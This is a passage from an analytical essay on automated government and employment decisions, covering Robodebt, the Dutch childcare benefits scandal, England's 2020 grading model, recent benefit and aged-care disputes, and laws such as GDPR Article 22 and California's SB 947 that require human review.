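Few participants in the vignette experiments had anything at stake, but people have lost money or university places because of automated public systems, and official inquiries have recorded some of what they said. Their complaints are hard to interpret because these cases usually combined a faulty calculation, a flawed law and officials who ignored objections. One way to separate these causes is to ask what would have happened if clerks had applied the same rule by hand, or if the same computer had applied a more lenient rule.

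### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. Bill Shorten, a later minister for government services, said it automated the whole cycle from matching the data to issuing the debt notice, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

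The main fault was in the arithmetic. Leanne, an invented casual worker, picks fruit for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each and claiming no benefit. In the other 13 she has no income and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, claimants lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$150 in a fortnight. Leanne has followed the rules and owes nothing.

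Leanne's tax record shows only that she earned A$26,000 that year. Income averaging spreads this evenly, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. Someone earning A$1,000 would lose A$425 of the benefit and receive A$175. The system calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,525. She has to pay it unless she can find payslips from years ago.

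Averaging a person's pay is accurate when that pay is steady, but it produces errors for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not calculated income as the law required, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

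The commission also found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", a passage that the next prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the welfare agency design its processes around the people they are meant to serve.

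A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake about Leanne, and her debt would have been just as false and unlawful. A computer that used her real fortnightly earnings would not have harmed her. But a clerk would have needed time for each case, and might have wondered why a fruit picker had earned the same amount in July as in January. Automation seems to have allowed a bad method to be used on a mass scale.

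She could also have appealed, and might well have won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. This supports Huq's doubt about rights that people have to exercise individually.

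### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the affair as discrimination through the unregulated use of algorithms. The tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty calls the model self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without anyone programming the change.

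The model helped choose which parents a civil servant would check but didn't decide that anyone had committed fraud, so in the terms used for Ruth's claim it was decision support. The selection was still unfair. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks and other supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

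If a check found that parents had paid less than their required share of childcare costs, the repayment rules allowed the Dutch authorities to reclaim the entire benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, and the state pays €9,000 on condition that the parents pay the other €1,000. If the parents pay only €900, the authorities could demand the full €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule might take back a tenth of the benefit, or €900.

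DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office ordered a couple to repay all their childcare benefit at €1,500 a month, more than the mother, Gerda, earned. When they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal. Some of these families may have had other problems, so the figure doesn't show how many children would have stayed at home without the debts.

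Officials made the law harsher in practice, in ways that did not require a computer. From 2012 they treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly, regarded dual nationality as suspicious, and stopped allowances without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

The tax authority's repayment policy seems to have caused most of the damage, while the model affected who suffered it. If the authority had chosen which parents to check by lottery, the suffering would have fallen more evenly across ethnic groups, but a similar number of families would have faced ruin. If it had kept the model and reclaimed only what parents owed, parents of foreign descent would still have been checked disproportionately often, which is unjust, but most would have lost an afternoon and perhaps a few hundred euros.

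The Dutch parliament's second inquiry came to a similar view. The first conclusion of Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law", 2024) is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. The inquiry also blamed all three branches of the state. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024) says it found that cabinet and parliament failed the public, bodies such as the tax authority acted unlawfully, and the courts offered no protection.

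The Dutch parents had civil servants to check their files and judges to hear their appeals, but both failed them. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the inquiry, said when he presented its findings that nobody could repair the victims' feeling that the rules of a constitutional state did not apply to them. Several victims had told his committee that the Netherlands could do nothing more for them and their children.

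The Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down Mark Rutte's cabinet in January 2021. Families have waited much longer for redress. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help over children who had been taken into care. Thirty had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were back at home.

### England's school grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find another way to grade pupils. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils within each grade. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, an official analysis, exam boards then calculated the final grades from the rankings, the school's past results and the pupils' earlier attainment.

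A hypothetical history class has 20 pupils. In a typical recent year at the school, one pupil got an A*, three got an A, six a B, seven a C and three a D. This year the teacher expects two A*s and five As, and ranks Amira fifth, with an A. The model assigns grades in rank order, in the usual proportions, so the first pupil gets the A*, the next three get As, and Amira gets the first B. If her class had done better in earlier exams than previous classes had, the model would have raised the whole distribution a little, though perhaps not enough to give her an A.

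Amira lost her A because of how earlier pupils at her school had done, not because anyone had looked at her essays and found them worse than her teacher thought. Emails in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file from a freedom of information request, include a warning that the method would significantly penalise fast-improving schools and a question about what support pupils would get if they needed to appeal.

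Ofqual had a reason to distrust the teachers' A-level grades. They were about 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results, as Dickens reported in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*. In its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), Ofqual told schools to expect national results broadly in line with earlier years. The model achieved this, reducing the share of A and A* grades from the teachers' 37.7% to 27.6%. It lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020).

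Pupils received these results on Thursday 13 August. By Monday 17 August the policy had been dropped, and every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ministers had been able to defend the model while the argument was about national averages, but once results were out it was about people like Amira. Nobody could show her an exam script to justify a B.

The outcry was also about class. *A-level results 2020* (Carr, 2020) reported that poorer pupils' grades had fallen further, while Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. Ofqual responded in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across social groups, with richer pupils losing more at A and A* and poorer pupils losing more at lower grades. Both accounts can be true, because which group lost more depends on which grades one counts.

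Most of the disappointment followed from the decision to hold down grades in a year without exams. Human examiners told to cut the share of top grades by ten percentage points without seeing any work would have disappointed roughly as many pupils. The model's designers chose school history as the yardstick, and that choice affected which pupils lost out. Ministers solved the problem by dropping the target and accepting much higher grades than usual, but this did nothing for a pupil whose teacher had been too strict and whose school had a poor record.

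### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025, Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The Home Office, which runs border control, had matched claimants' names against airline passenger information and sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. This matching involved no sophisticated model. The best account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

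The information recorded passengers' intended travel, so a family that booked a flight but stayed at home could appear to have left. A family from Northern Ireland could also appear never to have returned if it flew out of Belfast, came home through Dublin and crossed the land border by car. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes how Sharna Vincent's family cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. Two years later, she received a letter questioning her claim.

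HMRC knew about these weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for evidence that the claimant was still working in Britain, and removed 12% of the matches from the list. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead, so a workshop of operational and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

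HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended each family's payments. For trips to most European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By March 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 13,700 of the families were eligible and 9,600 were not, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Claimants described the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment, and the stress of proving that they lived in their own country.

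The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. After the outcry, HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check and automatically restarted payments for about 40% of eligible claimants. If that figure applies to all 13,700 families, the check could have spared about 5,500 of them. The other 8,200 would still have lost their payments, because HMRC's policy was to stop payments before making enquiries.

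HMRC has now changed the policy as well as the check. Since March 2026, it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments, and has excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland from its checks. HMRC still uses the data match, which had found thousands of incorrect payments, and estimates that the 2025 enquiries saved £60 million. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

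### Staff who cannot change the answer

A newer dispute in Australia is more directly about automation. Since November 2025, assessors who visit older people to see how much help they need at home have entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns each person to one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Assessors can't change a level they think is wrong. The government removed that power, against expert advice, so that people with the same answers would get the same funding.

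In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. He wanted the law to let assessors override the algorithm. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months. Critics have called some of the assessments "cruel" and "inhumane", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Anne Ruston, an opposition senator, said that older Australians "should not be reduced to a score generated by a computer". Americans told pollsters nearly the same thing in 1971.

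The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, so nobody knows how often it fails. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while other requests were withdrawn or invalid. The success rate of 59% among decided reviews is high, but people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than people who don't. Some of the anger also has causes that even a perfect algorithm would not fix. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits, rising prices and the fees older people pay alongside flaws in the tool.

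Even so, the ban on overriding the result causes harm that is hard to blame on anything but how the government chose to automate. The assessor has met the woman and may see that the score is wrong, but has to send it anyway. The government has promised an independent review, due in the first half of 2027, and expects to open a route for exceptional cases in January, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

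In another Australian case, the software was harsher than the law, which makes it possible to see the software's effect almost in isolation. In 2022, Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off payments to a job seeker who had missed a compulsory activity. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody added this step to the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically without giving officials a chance to be lenient. The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, until outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

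### Automation that people accept

All these cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. Tax in the Nordic countries is a useful comparison. Norway's tax authority fills in most people's returns with figures from employers and banks, and treats the return as submitted if the taxpayer changes nothing. Many people's tax is therefore settled without any official looking at their case, and this rarely causes much controversy.

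Robodebt also relied on income figures from a tax office. Yearly totals are right for a yearly tax, but Leanne's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The Norwegian taxpayer can check and correct the figures before they take effect. She also gets the same form as her neighbours and the members of parliament who wrote the tax law, so getting one doesn't suggest that she is suspected of fraud. People would presumably be less willing to accept the authority's computers if the system treated every missing bank statement as a crime.

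Still, a lack of protest is weak evidence that people approve of a system or that it works. Some taxpayers may overpay for years because they never check the form. A clearer example is Britain's 2024 travel-data pilot, which kept the payroll check. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 families and found that 61% were ineligible. The other 39%, about 1,400 families, apparently lost their payments for a time though they had done nothing wrong. The practice became a national scandal only in 2025, when HMRC extended it to more than six times as many families.

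## Laws that guarantee a human decision

European law already limited automated decisions when the Dutch tax authority was scoring parents and Ofqual was calculating grades. The limit helped neither the parents nor the pupils, because it covered only decisions made by a machine alone. Dutch civil servants checked the parents' files, and Ofqual argued that its grades weren't automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Legislators therefore have to settle how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, and they have given several answers since France first tried in 1978.

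### From French files to a European rule

France's law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms was stricter with courts than with anyone else. When judging someone's conduct, a court could not base its decision even partly on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. A government office or a company like a bank could use such a profile, provided it wasn't the only basis for the decision. The law also let people find out and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

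In March 1974, Le Monde revealed a government plan called SAFARI to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The headline called it "la chasse aux Français" (the hunt for the French). The scandal led the government to appoint a commission, whose report prepared the way for the 1978 law. People objected to the state being able to combine its files, much like the fear that Lubar found in Germany and the Netherlands. The outcry is weaker evidence that the French public had asked for limits on machine decisions in particular.

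Article 15 of the European data protection directive of 1995 extended a version of the French rule to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. Exceptions covered contracts and decisions authorised by law, usually with safeguards such as a chance to put one's point of view.

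The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while it was drafting the directive. In 1990 it said the rule would protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them, because they would lose that chance if powerful institutions decided on the basis of a "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibility.

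The second reason doesn't fit the rule very well. An official who trusts the computer too much is still involved, so the decision isn't obviously "solely" automated, and Article 15 might not have covered it.

Neither reason depended on a finding about public opinion. The directive's broader purpose was to let personal data move between countries with different privacy laws, so regulators probably shaped Article 15 more than public concern did.

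### Article 22 clause by clause

The best-known version of the rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in May 2018. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR doesn't define "solely", but guidance from Europe's data protection regulators requires human involvement to be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Ruth's original refusal was clearly based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker rings her and makes up his own mind, the decision falls outside Article 22. The officer who has under two and a half minutes for each draft is a harder case, because he has the authority to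 reject the draft but could hardly consider all the relevant data in that time.

The effect must also be significant. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of a computer refusing an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Losing £570 when she has no income would surely be significant for Ruth, while seeing an advertisement for shoes normally wouldn't be.

An organisation may still use a solely automated decision in three cases: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

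When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify what they are. A benefit office would probably rely on a law, so Ruth's protection would depend on the safeguards her legislators had written into it.

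In practice, Article 22 of the GDPR often guarantees human review only on appeal. A lender can let its computer refuse every application below a threshold, as long as a person reconsiders the refusals that applicants challenge. Applicants who don't challenge a refusal get no human review.

Article 22 is also poor evidence of what Europeans wanted when the EU adopted it in 2016, because its drafters took most of it from the directive.

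### Credit scores and explanations

The EU's Court of Justice considerably widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. For example, a hypothetical applicant named Jonas Weber asks his bank for €8,000 to replace his van. The bureau calculates that he has an 86% chance of repaying. The bank refuses almost everyone below 90%, so a clerk signs the refusal.

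If Jonas complains, the bank can reply that a clerk made the decision, and the bureau can reply that it only supplied a number. The bank can't explain the number because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it, and the bureau doesn't want to reveal a trade secret. In the real case, a woman couldn't get a loan. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its method in general terms, but argued that its customers made the decisions.

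The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". If Jonas's bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 90%, it surely draws strongly on the score. If its clerks read payslips and approve 400 of those applicants, the answer is much less clear. But the bank can no longer be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having someone sign a form. This brings the rule closer to the concern the Commission raised in 1992.

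In February 2025 the same court decided what a person can find out about such a score. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Jonas, for example, might learn that he would have scored 91% with one fewer missed payment. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

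Both rulings came from complaints that individuals pursued for years, and neither shows much about public opinion. They partly answer Huq's doubt about rights that people must exercise individually, because a ruling on one person's score can force a credit bureau to change how it treats millions of people.

### Oversight by design, and a looser rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for her own tendency to trust it too much, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

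Unlike Article 22, these duties don't depend on whether a decision is solely automated, so they can also cover a score that a caseworker reads before deciding. But Article 14 doesn't entitle Ruth to have a person decide her claim. A benefit office could comply by having a well-trained supervisor watch the system without ever reading her file.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The public will therefore go without the protection for at least sixteen more months. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late.

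There is a little evidence that the public was involved in the AI Act. The Commission's 2020 consultation drew 1,215 responses, 406 of them from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. But people who answer a Commission consultation are even less typical of the population than people who answer online polls. The postponement came from a package meant to reduce the burden on business.

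Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, a solely automated decision with a significant effect was unlawful unless it fell under an exception. Such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder for an organisation to claim that a person was involved when they signed off the decision without reading the file.

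In 2021 the British government consulted on removing Article 22 altogether, and most of those who responded to the proposal opposed it. The government dropped the idea but still relaxed the prohibition. These objections may have saved the right to human review, though the respondents included many organisations and were not a sample of the public.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to amend Article 22. Its draft would turn the prohibition into a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the law that delayed the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it.

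The argument for the change is that "necessary" is currently unclear. Jonas's bank could employ clerks to assess every loan, so on a strict reading it never needs a computer to decide, and the exception would be almost useless. The argument against the change is that the new wording would remove a reason to keep the clerks. Jonas could still ask for a person to look at his case, but only after the bank had refused him, and only if he knew he could ask.

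### California's No Robo Bosses Act

The California legislature took up automated decisions in the workplace. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes one of the cases behind the bill, that of Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer. His entry pass stopped working, then he lost access to the company's systems, and finally security escorted him out. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to discover that a previous manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Diallo lost three weeks' pay and eventually left.

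Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt to prevent such dismissals, SB 7, passed both chambers in September 2025. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, published a coalition's letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The coalition called the bill one of the first in the nation to address "management by machine with no human oversight".

Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He agreed that employers could harm workers with these systems, but he objected to making businesses give notice of "even the most innocuous tools", according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). He also disliked a ban on using customer ratings as the main data for decisions about workers, because he thought it might stop companies from rewarding good workers. He wanted to see first whether forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would work.

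In 2026 McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, which was narrowed further before Newsom signed it on 30 September. The table compares the March draft, as the Senate committee described it, with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site.

| | March 2026 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
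| When a person must check a dismissal | Whenever a system assists the decision | When the employer primarily relies on a system |
| What the check involves | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| What the worker can get | A copy of 12 months of her data | A description of her data |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |
| Who can bring a case | The Labor Commissioner, prosecutors or the worker | The Labor Commissioner or prosecutors |

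From 1 July 2027, no employer in the state may rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result, and must tell the employee in writing that it did so. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. The penalty is $500 for each violation.

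An example in the National Law Review (2026) shows the difference between "solely" and "primarily". Software reads an employee's timecards and flags her for chronic absenteeism. If the employer dismisses her automatically, it has relied solely on the software and broken the law. If a manager wants to dismiss her mainly because of the flag, the employer is relying primarily on the software, so someone must check the flag first. The reviewer might find that she was on protected leave, and the employer would then have to disregard the flag.

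A third possibility is that the manager claims the flag was only one of several equally important reasons. Nobody would then have to corroborate the flag or send her a notice. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and litigants will probably test its meaning, according to another analysis in the National Law Review (2026).

The law puts some of the burden of proof on the employer. If someone shows in court that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who never gets a notice may not know there was a system to complain about. The burden-of-proof clause also refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from drafts that protected gig workers, whose apps can deactivate them. An employer might argue that the clause doesn't cover an ordinary dismissal.

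The corroboration requirement can also fail to catch errors in the underlying data. The reviewer may use "other relevant" information, such as witness interviews, but may instead rely only on the data behind the original output. If the timecards are wrong, a reviewer who compares the flag with them will confirm the mistake.

The law may not have protected Diallo. He was working under a contract, and the final version excludes independent contractors. It also covers only systems that use techniques such as statistical modelling or AI to produce an output such as a score or recommendation. A program that locks people out when nobody renews their contracts may not do this. A reviewer who looked only at the data would have seen, correctly, that nobody had renewed Diallo's contract.

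### Unions, employers and the missing public

Unions were the main backers of SB 947. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and 22 of the 31 supporters listed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) were unions or union federations. Most of the others were groups campaigning on technology, privacy or workers' rights. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reported that, after the signing, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, presented the law as an example of what happens when workers lead.

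The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, Uber, Lyft, and associations of hospitals, restaurants and farmers. Cities, counties and school administrators also opposed the bill, which would bind them as employers.

Employers' influence is clearest in what the bill lost. In 2025, CalChamber's *Employment-Related Legislation Headed to the Governor* reported that 28 of the 29 bills the chamber had labelled "Cost Drivers" had been stopped or amended, leaving only SB 7 on the governor's desk. The chamber objected to the number of notices the bill would require and to treating contractors like employees. The 2026 law requires no notice before use and excludes contractors. The governor's veto presumably gave these objections their force, since the legislature had passed SB 7 despite them.

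Public opinion is harder to find in the record. The supporters' most striking figures came from a 2025 survey of managers by the careers website ResumeBuilder. It found that 60% used AI for critical decisions about workers, and that 20% of those, or 12% of all the managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. If the sample was sound, these figures are evidence of how employers use AI, but they don't measure what the public wants.

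Few Americans would let AI make the final choice in hiring, so a law based on public opinion would probably have covered it. According to a comparison of the two bills in the National Law Review (2026), SB 7 would have covered hiring decisions, but SB 947 doesn't. Job applicants have less organised support than employees do.

Benefit claimants have still less protection. In the same session, SB 1248 would have stopped state agencies from basing an adverse decision about services such as public benefits solely on a system's output, which would have helped someone in Ruth's position. The Senate Appropriations Committee ended the bill's progress by holding it, according to the Assembly labour committee, so the session produced a law about dismissals but none about refused benefits. The Appropriations Committee can hold a bill for several reasons, including its cost.

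Public concern may still have limited what opponents could argue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the business coalition wrote that it appreciated concerns about workers losing their jobs "solely based on automated tools", but argued that the bill was badly aimed. It did not defend letting software fire people, perhaps because it knew how unpopular that position would be. McNerney appealed to the same concern when he said that AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, though that phrase fits fears of AI escaping human control better than it fits software that flags a timecard. The influence of public concern is an inference from how both sides argued, and it can explain the bill's general principle better than its details.

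### Clinical judgement and AB 1979

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, a health care bill that had gone through a similar process. The California Nurses Association (2026), a union, sponsored the bill and headed its fact sheet for the March draft "Keep health care in human hands". The union argued that AI systems hold no licence, that no board can discipline them, and that nobody can hold them accountable as they would a nurse. Besides accountability, the union was worried about jobs, and mentioned AI agents that a developer had promoted as replacements for nurses at $9 an hour.

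The March draft would have banned AI from performing activities that require professional judgement, including patient assessments and clinical documentation. The California Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, objected that this would prohibit AI from giving early alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and drafting discharge instructions. It agreed that AI should support professionals and not replace them, but thought the bill didn't distinguish between the two.

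By April the bill had changed a good deal. The California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarised it as barring clinical decisions based solely on a system's output and requiring a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), instead requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement.

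A nurse who accepts every recommendation without thinking still has the ability to judge, so the final version of the bill is aimed at employers who would stop her from disagreeing. The Australian government did this to its assessors when it removed their power to override an algorithm. The bill also bans AI from independently performing any clinical function that legally requires a licence, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform one. By July the Medical Board of California, the state's medical regulator, was neutral on the bill (*Legislative Analysis*, 2026).

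Liz Ortega, who authored a related bill, AB 2575, claimed in a press release from the California Nurses Association (2026) that "most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call". Pew's national figures on AI diagnosis suggest that she was right. But the fact that a law agrees with a poll doesn't show that the poll caused the law. Nurses and hospitals negotiated over AB 1979, and both had their own reasons to want professionals in charge.

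### Cost, delay and lost accuracy

The business coalition mainly objected that complying with SB 947 would be expensive and that any misstep could lead to costly litigation, even for the smallest employers. The Assembly labour committee cites an estimate that the state would probably spend at least millions of dollars a year administering the law, and notes that a courtroom costs about $10,500 for an eight-hour day. Nobody knows how many cases there will be. These estimates also applied to earlier drafts, which created more duties and let workers sue.

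The staff time needed for human review depends mainly on when the reviewer gets involved. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 loan applications a year and refuses 20,000 of them, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 33,300 hours, or roughly 20 full-time employees. If the bank reviews only contested refusals, and applicants contest 5% of refusals, the reviews would take about 333 hours, which one person could do in ten weeks.

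Article 22 often allows the cheaper arrangement, in which a person reviews a decision only on request, and Britain has now made this the general rule. It costs less because 19,000 of the people refused never ask for a review. SB 947 requires a check before a dismissal takes effect, but it covers only discipline and dismissal, which are much rarer than loan applications.

Delay is a stronger objection when waiting is dangerous. A sepsis alert is useful because it comes before a nurse has noticed anything, so a rule that delayed it could kill patients. A rule that lets the alert through at once and leaves the treatment to the nurse avoids most of this problem, and the final AB 1979 seems to allow that. The nurses' union objects that AI can itself slow clinicians down, citing a study in which those who used it to draft messages to patients spent 22% longer checking for mistakes. If so, when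 employers promise that someone will check a system's work, the checking will use up some of the time the system saves.

For Ruth, delay could be worse than a mistake that someone quickly corrects. If a caseworker had to approve every advance, honest claimants who now get their money in days might wait weeks. A legislature could require a human decision only for refusals and let the computer pay everyone else. None of the laws described here makes exactly that distinction for benefits, though Article 22 comes close in practice, since people rarely contest a decision in their favour.

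The objection about accuracy is that a reviewer may replace a correct result with an incorrect one, as Huq argued about probation officers. The business coalition added that SB 947 could discourage development of tools that reduce bias in decisions about workers. If software is fairer than managers, a law that makes it more expensive to use could leave more workers subject to managers' less fair decisions.

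SB 947 limits the harm a bad reviewer can do. A reviewer who doubts the software can prevent the employer from using its output against an employee, but the law doesn't require anyone to review the employees whom the software cleared. Reviewers' mistakes are therefore likely to let some people who deserved dismissal keep their jobs. Many employees would accept that, though their colleagues and employers might not. In parole decisions, by contrast, a reviewer who wrongly overrides a high risk score can put the public in danger.

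## Whether human review works

Laws that promise human review assume that the reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked this assumption against research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight that any of these policies require.

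Green also argued that the policies do harm, because officials who believe human review works approve systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, might be inaccurate and biased, but still let judges consult it when sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green replied that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that a court that distrusts the score shouldn't let it affect sentences.

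An agency can also promote an algorithm and then point to the human check when the algorithm is criticized. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but told critics that it was only a second opinion.

### Approval without examination

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, sent a letter, signed by one of its own doctors, refusing to pay because the test was not "medically necessary".

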